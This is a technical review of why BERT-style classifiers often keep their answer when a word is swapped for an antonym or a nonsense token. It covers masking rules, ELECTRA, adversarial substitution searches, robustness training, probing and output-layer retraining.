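BERT's training program selects 15% of the tokens in a text and computes the loss only on those. It replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a mask marker and 10% with random tokens, and leaves 10% unchanged. *Typhoon* (2023), a paper about choosing which tokens to mask, notes that researchers long treated this "80-10-10" rule as standard. Under the rule, 12% of all tokens in the text become mask markers, 1.5% become random tokens, and 1.5% stay the same but must still be predicted. The rule exists because fine-tuning texts contain no mask markers, so a model that had made predictions only at mask markers might be badly prepared for them.

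At a replacement rate of 1.5%, a 20-token sentence has a 26% chance of containing at least one random token. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* that the loss is slightly higher on random tokens than on masked ones. One reason they give is that predictions must be "invariant to large changes in the input embeddings", which nearly describes undersensitivity.

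BERT's predictions for visible words seem to support this. Amrami and Goldberg (2019), in *Towards better substitution-based word sense induction*, used BERT to suggest substitutes for a word in its sentence, to group its uses by meaning. They noticed that BERT often predicted substitutes from the context alone, even when it could see the word. For "dogs" in "my dogs are brown", one probable substitute was "eyes". They attribute this to the random tokens in pretraining, but give only this example and no measurement.

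A model that made full use of the visible word would do the same. When BERT has to predict a token and the text shows a word there, that word is the original half the time and random the other half. Let p(v) be the probability that the context alone gives to the visible word v, and let V be the size of the vocabulary. Then

P(v is the original word) ≈ p(v) / (p(v) + 1/V)

With a vocabulary of 30,000, the results are as follows.

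| Probability of the word given its context | Probability that it is the original |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 9% |

If the visible word is random, it contains no information about the word it replaced, so an ideal model divides the remaining probability among other words according to the context alone. In the example, it should rank "dogs" first and then words such as "eyes". Amrami and Goldberg's observation therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores "dogs".

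According to the formula, an ideal model should discount "burg" in "The women are doing burg", because the context makes that word extremely improbable, but it should hardly discount "cold" when it replaces "hot", or one city when it replaces another. Random-token corruption is therefore a better explanation for GradObstinate's nonsense replacements than for antonyms and name swaps.

### Does the corruption rule matter?

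Wettig and colleagues pretrained large encoders with different versions of the rule, all starting from a masking rate of 40% instead of 15%, and then fine-tuned them. These are some of the resulting scores.

| Pretraining | MNLI | Quora | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask markers only | 84.5 | 88.1 | 92.8 |
| 35% masked, 5% random | 84.5 | 87.9 | 92.6 |
| 40% masked, 5% unchanged | 84.2 | 87.8 | 93.3 |
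| 80-10-10 | 84.3 | 87.9 | 93.0 |

The differences are tiny, and some may be due to chance because each version was pretrained only once. Wettig and colleagues recommend using mask markers alone, since a fine-tuned model can adapt to complete sentences whichever version was used in pretraining. But the scores come from ordinary test examples, so they are weak evidence about undersensitivity.

They also took a measurement that bears more directly on undersensitivity, estimating at each layer how much information the vector at a token's position carries about that token. In every version, the early layers lost some of this information as they took in more of the context. The loss was faster in models pretrained with random tokens, which made the visible word a less reliable guide to the original one.

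Models that had to predict unchanged tokens recovered some of the lost information in their last few layers. Wettig and colleagues think that these layers restore it from the context. If so, they could restore the wrong information after a replacement, because the surrounding words still suggest the original word. If "burg" replaced "yoga", for example, its vector might become more like the vector for "yoga". This is a conjecture, and the measurements come from pretrained models before fine-tuning. One could test it by fine-tuning the same encoders on NLI and comparing how often their predictions stay unchanged when a word is replaced by a random word or an antonym.

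Two earlier results are evidence against the corruption rule being the main cause. The models that Feng et al. and Mudrakarta et al. tested had no BERT-style pretraining but still ignored important words. RoBERTa uses the same 80-10-10 rule as BERT and had much more pretraining, yet it was vulnerable to name swaps on fewer questions.

### ELECTRA and replaced words

If random tokens teach BERT to see past wrong words, an encoder that learns to detect wrong words should be less undersensitive. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, designed such an encoder. Its pretraining uses two networks. A small generator fills in masked tokens, as BERT does, and a larger discriminator reads the completed text and classifies every token as original or replaced. The discriminator's probability that token t is original is

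D(x, t) = sigmoid(w · h_t)

where h_t is the token's final vector, w is a learned weight vector, and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. If the generator happens to produce the original word, that word counts as original. After pretraining, the researchers discard the generator and fine-tune the discriminator, which is the model called ELECTRA.

How much this teaches the discriminator about a word depends on the generator. Let m be the share of tokens masked, p the true probability of word v in its context, and g the generator's probability for it. If the rest of the text is intact, then

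P(v is a replacement) = m · g · (1 − p) / ((1 − m) · p + m · g)

In the sentence "The soup was too hot to eat", suppose "hot" and "cold" each have a true probability of 0.4 and the generator assigns them the same probabilities. With m = 0.15, either word has a 9% chance of being a replacement, so the discriminator gains nothing by telling them apart here. If the generator gives "brown" a probability of 0.05 when its true probability is 0.001, "brown" is a replacement about 90% of the time it appears.

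Pretraining therefore teaches ELECTRA to detect out-of-place words, but does much less to teach it to distinguish antonyms that fit equally well. Even when the model detects an odd word, its predicted label may not change, because the cross-entropy loss in fine-tuning doesn't require it to use that information.

SQuAD2.0 provides an indirect test, since about half of its evaluation questions have no answer in the passage. A model that detects when a question and passage don't match should gain more on this dataset than on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer. The table gives the percentage of large models' answers that exactly matched the reference.

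| Encoder | SQuAD | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained by Clark and colleagues | 88.0 | 84.7 |
| ELECTRA, same amount of computation | 88.7 | 86.9 |
| RoBERTa | 88.9 | 86.5 |
| XLNet | 89.7 | 87.9 |
| ELECTRA, longer training | 89.7 | 88.0 |

With equal computation, ELECTRA beat BERT by 0.7 points on SQuAD and 2.2 on SQuAD2.0. Clark and colleagues suggest that training to tell real tokens from plausible fakes may help a model recognise unanswerable questions. However, XLNet did as well as the longer-trained ELECTRA on both datasets without training to detect replacements. The scores combine answerable and unanswerable questions, so they don't measure how often each model wrongly kept an answer after a word changed.

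Any advantage ELECTRA has might also come from learning from more tokens, since its loss covers all of them and BERT's covers only 15%. Clark and colleagues compared several intermediate designs on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI and SST-2. BERT averaged 82.2 and ELECTRA 85.0. When they computed ELECTRA's loss on only 15% of the tokens, its score fell to 82.4. A model that predicted the identity of every token, instead of detecting replacements, scored 84.3. Most of ELECTRA's gain on these tasks therefore seems to come from learning at every position.

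GradObstinate succeeded against ELECTRA on more than 95% of SST-2 inputs, so training a model to detect replaced tokens doesn't prevent undersensitivity in this kind of search. However, the experiment had no other encoder on SST-2 for comparison.

### Why antonyms have similar vectors

Masked-language-model pretraining may also make antonyms hard to distinguish, whatever the corruption rule. The probability of word w at a masked position depends on the dot product of its embedding, e_w, and a vector h that the encoder computes from the context. Ignoring any fixed preference for one word over another, the comparison between two words is

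log [P(hot) / P(cold)] = (e_hot − e_cold) · h

In "The soup was too ___ to eat", "hot" and "cold" are about equally likely, so the right-hand side should be close to zero, and training need not separate their embeddings in the direction of h. In "The soup was so ___ that it burnt her tongue", suppose "hot" is 99 times as likely as "cold". The right-hand side should then be log 99, or about 4.6, so the embeddings have to differ in that direction.

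Antonyms appear in many of the same contexts, so their embeddings should be similar but still differ in the directions needed to predict the right word when the context distinguishes them. BERT uses the same embeddings to read words and to predict them, so this similarity also affects its input. The same argument applies to names of the same type, which fits Welbl and colleagues' suggestion that country and city names have similar embeddings.

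Negation raises a related problem because "The soup is hot" and "The soup isn't hot" can appear in very similar passages. A model can therefore often predict nearby words without working out how "not" changes the meaning of "hot". Some passages do require this, though, and fine-tuning data may make "not" important again.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that antonym edits have little effect on an encoder's vectors. They made synonym and antonym edits to 500 MNLI pairs labelled entailment or contradiction, then plotted the vectors that a fine-tuned RoBERTa passed to its output layer. Both kinds of edited text lay fairly close to the originals. But the vectors represent whole texts after fine-tuning, so the plot can't show that pretraining caused this closeness. The plotting method, t-SNE, can also distort distances because it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two.

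Similar vectors can still produce different labels. BERT scored over 92% on NLI pairs whose two sentences differ by one word, so it can evidently detect many of these differences when the task depends on them.

### Tokens that keep reappearing

Some of GradObstinate's replacements may preserve the output because they contribute almost nothing. *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* lists the ten most frequent substitutes for some of the most commonly targeted words. An unprintable token, number 21955 in the vocabulary, appears in all 20 lists for DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and the start-of-text marker appears in 18. Another unprintable token, number 47119, is also common. No token appears more than once in the ten lists for ALBERT.

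The "DistilBERT" in these experiments was probably a compressed RoBERTa. BERT's vocabulary has only about 30,000 tokens, so a DistilBERT with that vocabulary could not have a token numbered 47119. RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000, and the lists use RoBERTa's start-of-text marker. If the model was a compressed RoBERTa, it is less surprising that the same tokens recur in both models, because they would share a vocabulary and one would have learned from the other.

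One conjecture is that the unprintable tokens were so rare in pretraining that their embeddings contain very little information. For a masked position, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output embedding of token j is

∂L/∂e_j = (p_j − y_j) h

where p_j is the model's probability for token j, and y_j is 1 if that token is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the token never occurs, y_j is always 0. Every update then pushes its embedding slightly away from the current context vector, whatever the context is about. The model learns that the token is unlikely but nothing about its meaning. That would make such a replacement little more than a deletion.

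The start-of-text marker needs a different explanation because it appears in every training text. It therefore doesn't favour any label, so it could also work as a kind of blank.

The search itself may be responsible instead. Because its steps have a fixed size, a token's entry rises furthest when its gradient keeps the same sign from step to step. This may happen more often with tokens that have unusual embeddings. ALBERT's lists are consistent with either explanation. ALBERT kept its output for every replacement in the transfer tests, so the search probably stopped almost immediately and returned roughly random tokens.

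One could test the conjecture by comparing these tokens with deletion, a mask marker and common random words in the same positions. Even if it's right, it can explain only some of the successes, since the lists also contain ordinary words such as "basket" for "dog" and "drama" for "Two". The list for "people" includes "people" itself. This may be the same word without a space in front, which RoBERTa's vocabulary treats as a separate token. If so, the edit hardly changed the text.

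### Training a model to keep its answer

Robustness training usually relies on the assumption that small changes to an input don't change its correct label. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this assumption can make a model undersensitive. A distance measure is aligned with the correct labels if every input with the same label as a given input x is closer to x than any input with a different label. If the measure isn't aligned, no single limit on the size of permitted changes can prevent both undersensitivity and oversensitivity.

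A two-dimensional example shows why. The original text is at (0, 0), and the correct label changes to the right of the line x = 1. A synonym edit at (0, 2) should keep the label, while an antonym edit at (1.2, 0) should change it. Suppose training forces the model to give the same label everywhere within a circle around the original.

With a radius of 1, the circle stays on the correct side of the line, but the synonym edit lies outside it, and the model may still mislabel that edit. Increasing the radius to 2 brings the synonym edit inside, but the circle then also covers the antonym edit and forces the wrong label on it. A distance measure that counted horizontal distances three times as much would solve the problem. The antonym edit would be 3.6 away and the line 3 away, so a circle of radius 2 would include the synonym edit without crossing the line.

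Finding such a measure for every input is as hard as the original task. Tramèr and colleagues prove this by showing that anyone with a perfectly aligned distance could build a perfect classifier by copying the label of the nearest known example.

The researchers tested the argument on handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, their model was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original, correct label if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then edited images within that limit so that people saw a different digit, which meant the guarantee covered changes that should have altered the model's answer. The model's label matched people's on 60% of the images edited by an algorithm and only 12% of those edited by hand.

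### Synonym training and antonym errors

Chen and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in text. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms during training while keeping the label. After each epoch, they ran two attacks. The synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the output changed. The antonym attack could replace only one word and succeeded if the output stayed the same.

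Chen and colleagues found that over 15 epochs of training on MNLI, the synonym attack's success rate against BERT fell from 36% to 11%, while the antonym attack's rose from 56% to 63%. They found similar trade-offs on Quora, MRPC and SNLI. Smaller training batches lowered the synonym attack's success rate further and raised the antonym attack's, which they attribute to overfitting on the synonym edits.

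They compared SAFER with A2T, a more traditional form of adversarial training, and with their own method, Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT). Each cell below gives the antonym attack's success rate, then the synonym attack's, in per cent. Lower is better for both.

| Training | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, RoBERTa | Quora, BERT | Quora, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 57.5 / 36.6 | 55.9 / 30.9 | 44.9 / 21.2 | 40.5 / 18.9 |
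| A2T | 56.5 / 21.7 | 56.8 / 19.8 | 36.3 / 14.7 | 42.4 / 13.0 |
| SAFER | 63.3 / 10.6 | 67.2 / 10.0 | 50.1 / 4.8 | 46.1 / 4.9 |
| BAT, triplet version | 34.3 / 25.7 | 33.0 / 27.5 | 16.2 / 15.7 | 13.0 / 16.9 |

SAFER raised the antonym rate by 5 to 11 points, but the rate was already between 40% and 58% after normal training. Most of the vulnerability to antonyms therefore existed before any robustness training.

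These rates overstate the number of errors because nobody checked the new labels, as with other such searches. Some of SAFER's increase could even be an improvement, since a model that used to change its output wrongly may now keep it when an antonym doesn't affect the correct label.

A2T made BERT much more resistant to synonym edits without making it more vulnerable to antonyms, and on Quora the antonym rate fell by nearly nine points. For RoBERTa, the antonym rate rose by only one or two points. A moderate gain in resistance to synonyms doesn't seem to require much loss of sensitivity.

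The choice of synonyms may explain part of SAFER's effect. Chen and colleagues took them from the nearest neighbours of each word in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that also places words close together when they appear in similar contexts. If some of these neighbours are antonyms, SAFER directly trains the model to ignore changes in meaning. Even a real synonym can be wrong in context. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind" becoming "the whole competition of human kind".

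Results were less consistent for negation. When the edit added or removed negation, as in changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it", there was a trade-off on Quora but no significant one on MNLI. The strong link between negation and contradiction in MNLI may keep the model sensitive to "not" even while it learns to ignore other changes.

### Pulling antonyms apart

BAT tries to correct the distances themselves. For each training text x, it makes a synonym edit x_f and an antonym edit x_o, then compares their vectors with the original's. The triplet version adds this term to the usual loss:

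λ · max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o))

Here d is a distance between 0 and 1 based on cosine similarity, m is a margin, and λ sets the weight of the term. If the synonym edit is 0.3 away from the original and the antonym edit is 0.2 away, a margin of 1 gives a penalty of 0.3 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.1 before weighting. With this margin, the penalty reaches zero only when the synonym edit has the same direction as the original and the antonym edit is as far away as possible. A pairwise version of BAT treats the two distances separately and gave similar but mostly weaker results against antonyms.

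The triplet version of BAT lowered the antonym attack's success rate by 23 to 29 percentage points compared with normal training, and reduced the synonym attack's success rate in all four cases. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs was 84.7%, up from 84.0% with normal training, and none of the four accuracies fell by more than about 0.3 points. Training can therefore make a model more resistant to both attacks at once, although BAT protects against synonym edits much less than SAFER does.

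In the plots of RoBERTa's vectors, BAT moved the antonym edits away from the originals and left the synonym edits close to them. Its extra loss term separates the antonym edits' vectors from those of the originals without giving the edits a new label, and the model then changes its output more often on these edits.

BAT's training and the attack both took their antonyms from WordNet, so the large improvement may not extend to names, unrelated words or other replacements that are not WordNet antonyms. The model may also have learned to change its output after an antonym edit even when the correct label stays the same, as when "great" becomes "bad" in the premise about the weather. Such a model would be oversensitive but would score as more robust under the attack.

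## Whether the replaced word is lost in the encoder or ignored by the classifier

When a word is replaced by its antonym, Balanced Adversarial Training pushes the edited text's vector away from the original's. This makes sense if the two vectors were too similar to begin with. If they already differed but the output layer gave the difference too little weight, retraining the output layer alone should be enough.

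The explanations for undersensitivity differ on whether the encoder loses the replaced word or the classifier ignores it. If pretraining is the cause, "hot" and "cold" have similar vectors from the start, so the encoder should represent the two versions of a text similarly. If unused dimensions are the cause, the vectors of the two versions should differ, but in directions that don't affect the output. If stored examples are the cause, the edited text's vector should end up close to the original's, because the layers gradually move both towards the stored label.

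Under the shortcut explanation, the replaced word could be either lost in the encoder or ignored by the classifier. Cross-entropy doesn't train an encoder to erase a word that the model's prediction doesn't depend on, but under gradient starvation the encoder may never learn to compare that word with the premise.

A replaced word might be easy to identify from the vector at its own position and still have almost no effect on the pooled vector, which is all that the output layer receives in classification.

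### Two tests of what the vectors contain

Suppose the pooled vector has only two numbers. The first shows whether the hypothesis contains a negative word, and the second shows whether the two sentences conflict. The output layer multiplies the first number by 3, adds the second, and outputs "contradiction" if the result is positive. The premise is again that two women are dancing in a park.

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
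|---|---|---|
| Vector for "Nobody is dancing" | (1, 1) | (1, 0.01) |
| Vector for "Nobody is swimming" | (1, −1) | (1, −0.01) |
| Scores | 4 and 2 | 3.01 and 2.99 |
| Scores if the output weights were 0 and 1 | 1 and −1 | 0.01 and −0.01 |

With either encoder, the model labels both hypotheses "contradiction", which is wrong for the second, so recording only labels can't distinguish the encoders. Changing the output weights to 0 and 1 would make both labels correct with Encoder A. It would also do so with Encoder B in principle, but in real texts many other differences would affect the second number too. If these moved it at random by up to 0.5 in either direction, with every value equally likely, the new weights would give the right label every time with Encoder A and 51% of the time with Encoder B. The output layer therefore ignores a verb that Encoder A preserves, while Encoder B loses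 the verb for practical purposes.

Researchers can tell the two cases apart with a probe, a small classifier trained on an encoder's vectors while the encoder is kept fixed. They can train the probe to distinguish original texts from edited ones. If it classifies only about 50% of new texts correctly, it has found no usable trace of the replaced word.

This works for nonsense replacements such as "burg", but less well for antonyms. If "cold" sometimes replaces "hot" and vice versa, both words occur in original and edited texts, so the probe could fail even when the vectors distinguish the words perfectly. A fairer test would train the probe to predict the word that the text contains or, better still, the new correct label. Even then, a high score would show only that the information is present, since the model's output may not depend on it.

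The other test is to discard the output layer and train a new one on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Everything before the output layer stays the same, so any improvement must come from information that the pooled vector already contained.

### What fine-tuning changes

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, used probes to test whether the smaller BERT forgets what it learned about language in pretraining. They fine-tuned it separately on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing (identifying the grammatical links between words). The table gives some of the probes' F1 scores, out of 100. For the last column, the probe used only the embeddings, before any layer had added context.

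| What the probe predicts | Pretrained BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | Embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.0 | 88.5 |
| Type of name | 96.2 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 89.6 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.9 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 79.3 |
| Relation between two things | 79.5 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 58.8 |

Fine-tuning lowered scores by at most 2.9 points on any of the eight probing tasks, so it doesn't erase most of what BERT learned about words and grammar. Merchant and colleagues suggest that the information is still there but the outputs don't always depend on it.

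However, these probes used the vectors at the words' own positions, so they can't show how much information reached the pooled vector. They also tested broad categories such as part of speech, which a model could get right without distinguishing "hot" from "cold", since both are adjectives.

To see which layers fine-tuning had changed, Merchant and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of 5,000 tokens in both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, then correlated the two sets of similarities. On sentences from Wikipedia, the correlation after MNLI training was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the pretrained one up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply. Both models changed more on text from their own task, so the correlation on MNLI pairs is probably lower than 0.84.

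BERT's accuracy on MNLI hardly fell when fine-tuning changed only its last two layers. If fine-tuning on MNLI makes BERT ignore particular words, it probably does so mostly in the layers near the top. If a word's meaning is already hard to recover from the lower layers, it was more likely lost in pretraining than in fine-tuning.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels further apart but largely preserves the original arrangement of the vectors. This could be a problem for antonym edits, because an original and its edit may stay close together if they start out that way and no similar pair in the training data has different labels. This is only an inference from their result, but it fits the pretraining explanation.

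Closeness alone doesn't settle the question, though. The cosine similarity of 0.98 that Chaturvedi and colleagues found after deleting the evidence for an answer makes it sound as if the deletion had almost no effect. But for two vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.98 means a distance of

√(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2

which is a fifth of their length. If deletions always moved the vector in much the same direction, even a linear output layer could detect them.

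### A new output layer on the same vectors

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether models that rely on a shortcut still represent the better evidence. They trained each network as usual, then replaced its output layer with one trained on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and shortcut was equally common.

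Two of their datasets contain text, and they used BERT for both. In MNLI, the shortcut is the link between negative words and contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic group such as women or Muslims. The table compares the new output layer with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Figures are accuracies in per cent.

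| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new output layer | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |
| Waterbirds (images) | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (images) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |

On CivilComments, the new output layer did as well on the worst group as a whole network trained with group DRO. On MNLI, it closed about three-quarters of the gap. BERT's pooled vector must therefore contain more than the shortcut after fine-tuning, including useful evidence that the original output layer underweighted.

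The MNLI result is less decisive than the image results. With the new output layer, BERT still misclassified a quarter of the worst group, either because it had lost information about those pairs or because they were hard for other reasons. The experiment also compared groups that differ in whether a negative word is present, without replacing any words. To test undersensitivity directly, one could train the new output layer on originals and edits with checked labels, then see whether its answer changes on new edits that didn't change the original layer's answer.

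Another of their experiments suggests when information is lost. Each image had a simple digit in its top half and a harder picture in its bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network had 0% accuracy on the worst group, much as Shah and colleagues had found. If the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a new linear classifier could still identify it accurately from the network's vectors. If it was a photograph of a car or truck, this worked well only when the digit didn't match the label in at least about 1% of the training images.

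An encoder therefore seems most likely to lose evidence when a shortcut has no exceptions and is much simpler than the evidence. The negative-word shortcut in MNLI has exceptions, so the encoder is less likely to lose the evidence completely there.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then asked whether methods such as group DRO produce better vectors or just better output weights. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Retraining the output layers of both networks changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across four image datasets and the same two text datasets, none of the special training methods beat ordinary training by more than 1–2% once the output layers were retrained.

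Most of the benefit of these methods therefore seems to come from the output weights. The choice of pretraining changed the vectors much more than these methods did. The pretraining explanation is still possible, since a new output layer can't recover a distinction the encoder never learned to represent well.

### Detecting an edit and ignoring it

If models ignore words mainly because they barely encode them, a model that can easily detect an edit should be less likely to ignore it. In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) measured how easily models learn to detect edits and found this pattern for several kinds of noise.

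1. Give every text a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Apply the edit to some proportion, p, of the training texts labelled 1.
3. Train the model to predict the labels. Because they are random, only the edit can help.
4. Test the model on new texts labelled 1, with and without the edit. The difference in accuracy is the edit's learnability.

They repeated this for values of p from 0.1% to 100% and averaged the results. Separately, they trained each model on its normal task and measured how much accuracy it lost when the test texts contained the edit. They used four models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and eight kinds of edit, such as typing errors and extra punctuation.

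The rank correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64 on IMDb, −0.82 on Yelp reviews and −0.70 on Quora. Models that more easily learned to detect an edit were worse at ignoring it.

The result suggests that models ignore edits they have trouble detecting, which favours the view that the word is lost in the encoder. But all eight edits were meant to preserve the correct label, so ignoring them was correct. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out swaps such as "female" for "male" because nothing marks the resulting text as edited, which is often true of antonym swaps too. They also caution that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

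Learnability also differs somewhat from what a probe measures. It measures how readily a model learns to use a difference when training can change the whole model, whereas a probe tests what a fixed encoder already represents. When p was 100%, every model learned to detect the edits well, so none of the edits was permanently undetectable.

An edit that a model easily learns to detect can still leave most of its outputs unchanged. On IMDb, RoBERTa learned to detect shuffled words more easily than five of the other seven edits. Yet in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa kept its label on 85% of shuffled SST-2 texts. The datasets differ, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that a model keeps its label only when it fails to detect the edit.

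### Different texts, different vectors

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that certain language models almost never map two different texts to the same vector. "Injective" means that different inputs always have different outputs. The theorem is relevant to whether the encoder loses the replaced word, but it may not settle the question.

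The proof considers the squared distance between two texts' vectors as a function of the model's parameters. Because the model's components are all real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this function is either zero for every choice of parameters or zero only on a set that randomly drawn parameters have zero probability of landing in. The first case is ruled out because it is always possible to construct parameters that give the two texts different vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1 can't move randomly initialised parameters into that set in any finite number of steps.

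"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" compared the vectors for about five billion pairs of texts in six language models and found no two that were identical. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.62, far above the threshold of 0.000001 for counting them as identical. The paper also presents an algorithm that reconstructs a text from a model's vectors. It recovered every token of 100 test texts from GPT-2's vectors, but it needs the vectors at every position, not just the last.

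The theorem covers the last token's vector in decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, where each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. It doesn't apply to BERT-type encoders, because their vectors also depend on later tokens and they classify from a marker at the start. BERT's components are similar enough to those of decoder-only models that a version of the theorem for encoders may well be possible.

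Even that version would explain little about undersensitivity, because it would rule out only complete loss, where a replacement leaves the vector exactly the same. Encoder B, whose vectors differ by only 0.02, would satisfy it. A network with random parameters that can't perform any task would also satisfy it, because the theorem holds before training begins.

It would also change how to interpret a failed probe. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information can't be the reason a probe fails on a model of this kind. The information may instead be in a form that the probe can't use, but then a classifier's linear output layer couldn't use it either.

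*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes strict from practical invertibility. Transformers aren't strictly invertible, because several of their components can map different inputs to the same output. They can still be invertible in practice if someone can find a function that recovers the original text. Undersensitivity depends more narrowly on whether one linear layer can get the correct label from the pooled vector.

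### Unrelated texts that models judge similar

A model can give the same output for texts that have almost nothing in common. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, searched for texts that a model wrongly accepts as paraphrases of a given sentence. Their search resembles GradObstinate's but generates the whole text from scratch. To keep the new text unrelated, they banned all the original's content words and at least 500 other words that the model scored as most similar to the original.

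For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer or the sellers are hoaxing, the search produced "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince". The model assigned a probability of at least 99% to this being a paraphrase. On 1,000 sentences from each dataset, the search succeeded 97.8% of the time against BERT on MRPC and 97.3% against RoBERTa on Quora. A version of the search that favoured fluent text succeeded 98.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively.

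These results show that a high paraphrase score does not reliably mean that two texts have similar meanings. They show less clearly that the encoder has lost the difference, because Song and colleagues looked at the model's output scores, and very different pooled vectors can produce the same score. The word "collision" is therefore misleading next to the theorem about injective models, where it means that the vectors are identical.

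Their check on relatedness is some evidence that encoders can represent the difference. They used BERTScore, which compares texts through the vectors an encoder gives their tokens. True paraphrases in MRPC scored 0.66 on average, while the search's texts scored −0.22. So one encoder's token vectors clearly separated texts that a fine-tuned classifier treated as paraphrases. But these weren't the classifier's own vectors, and the example about cannabis shows that the ban let some related words through, such as "Seller" and "marijuana".

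The weakness may come partly from pretraining. Of the texts found for one BERT model on MRPC, 64.5% also fooled another BERT that started from the same pretrained parameters but was fine-tuned with a different random seed. None fooled RoBERTa, but that may be partly because RoBERTa splits text into different tokens, which could disrupt nonsense text of this kind.

### Retraining the whole model

If the encoder has lost a distinction, a new output layer won't help, but training the whole model on suitable examples might. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected such examples for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* by paying people to edit texts so that the correct label changed. The editors had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The dataset covers IMDb reviews and SNLI pairs. Other workers checked the new labels for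 the SNLI pairs.

For each SNLI pair, the editors kept the hypothesis and wrote a new premise for each of the other two labels, then kept the premise and wrote new hypotheses in the same way. Every hypothesis therefore appears once with each label across the original pairs and those with edited premises. A model that uses only the hypothesis can label at most a third of these pairs correctly.

When Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on original SNLI pairs, its accuracy was more than 30 points lower on pairs with edited premises than on the originals. Training on originals and edits together improved its accuracy considerably on all the test sets. On IMDb, a recurrent network trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on edited reviews. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edited reviews. When both models were trained only on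 originals, BERT was more accurate than the recurrent network on the edited reviews.

These gains show that neither pretraining nor the network's design prevents the model from responding to such edits. They don't show whether the problem was in the encoder or the output layer, because training changed both, and the combined training set was also larger. The results of Welbl and colleagues' training on edited questions and Gupta and colleagues' entropy term are ambiguous in the same way.

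A more informative experiment would fine-tune BERT on the original pairs, then train two copies of it on the edited data. It would train only a new output layer in one copy and every layer in the other. If both copies improved equally on new edits, the original output layer had been ignoring the replaced words. If only the fully trained copy improved, the encoder had lost them.

Joshi and He examined the limits of counterfactual data in 2022. One limit may come from telling editors to change as little as possible. Suppose an editor turns "A wonderful film with a charming lead" into "A dreadful film with a charming lead". "Charming" now appears once with each label, so the model cannot learn from these two reviews that the word is favourable. Many such edits could make the model more sensitive to replacements for "wonderful" but less sensitive to replacements for "charming".

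The choice of words to edit is also somewhat arbitrary. When two people edited the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the places that at least one of them changed. In the longest reviews, the overlap was 16%. Training on one set of edits therefore leaves out many words whose replacement could equally well have changed the label.

Debiasing methods try to make a model rely less on a known shortcut, often by giving less weight in training to examples that the shortcut alone gets right. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), Mendelson and Belinkov found that these methods can make the shortcut easier to extract from the model's vectors.

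Debiasing may make a cue easier for a probe to find, even as the output depends on it less, because a model has to represent a cue to correct for it. For example, if "nobody" usually goes with contradiction but training now emphasises the exceptions, the model can do better by detecting "nobody" and treating the rest of the sentence differently. So a probe's success doesn't show that a model relies on what the probe finds, nor does a debiased model's better accuracy show that its encoder has discarded the shortcut.
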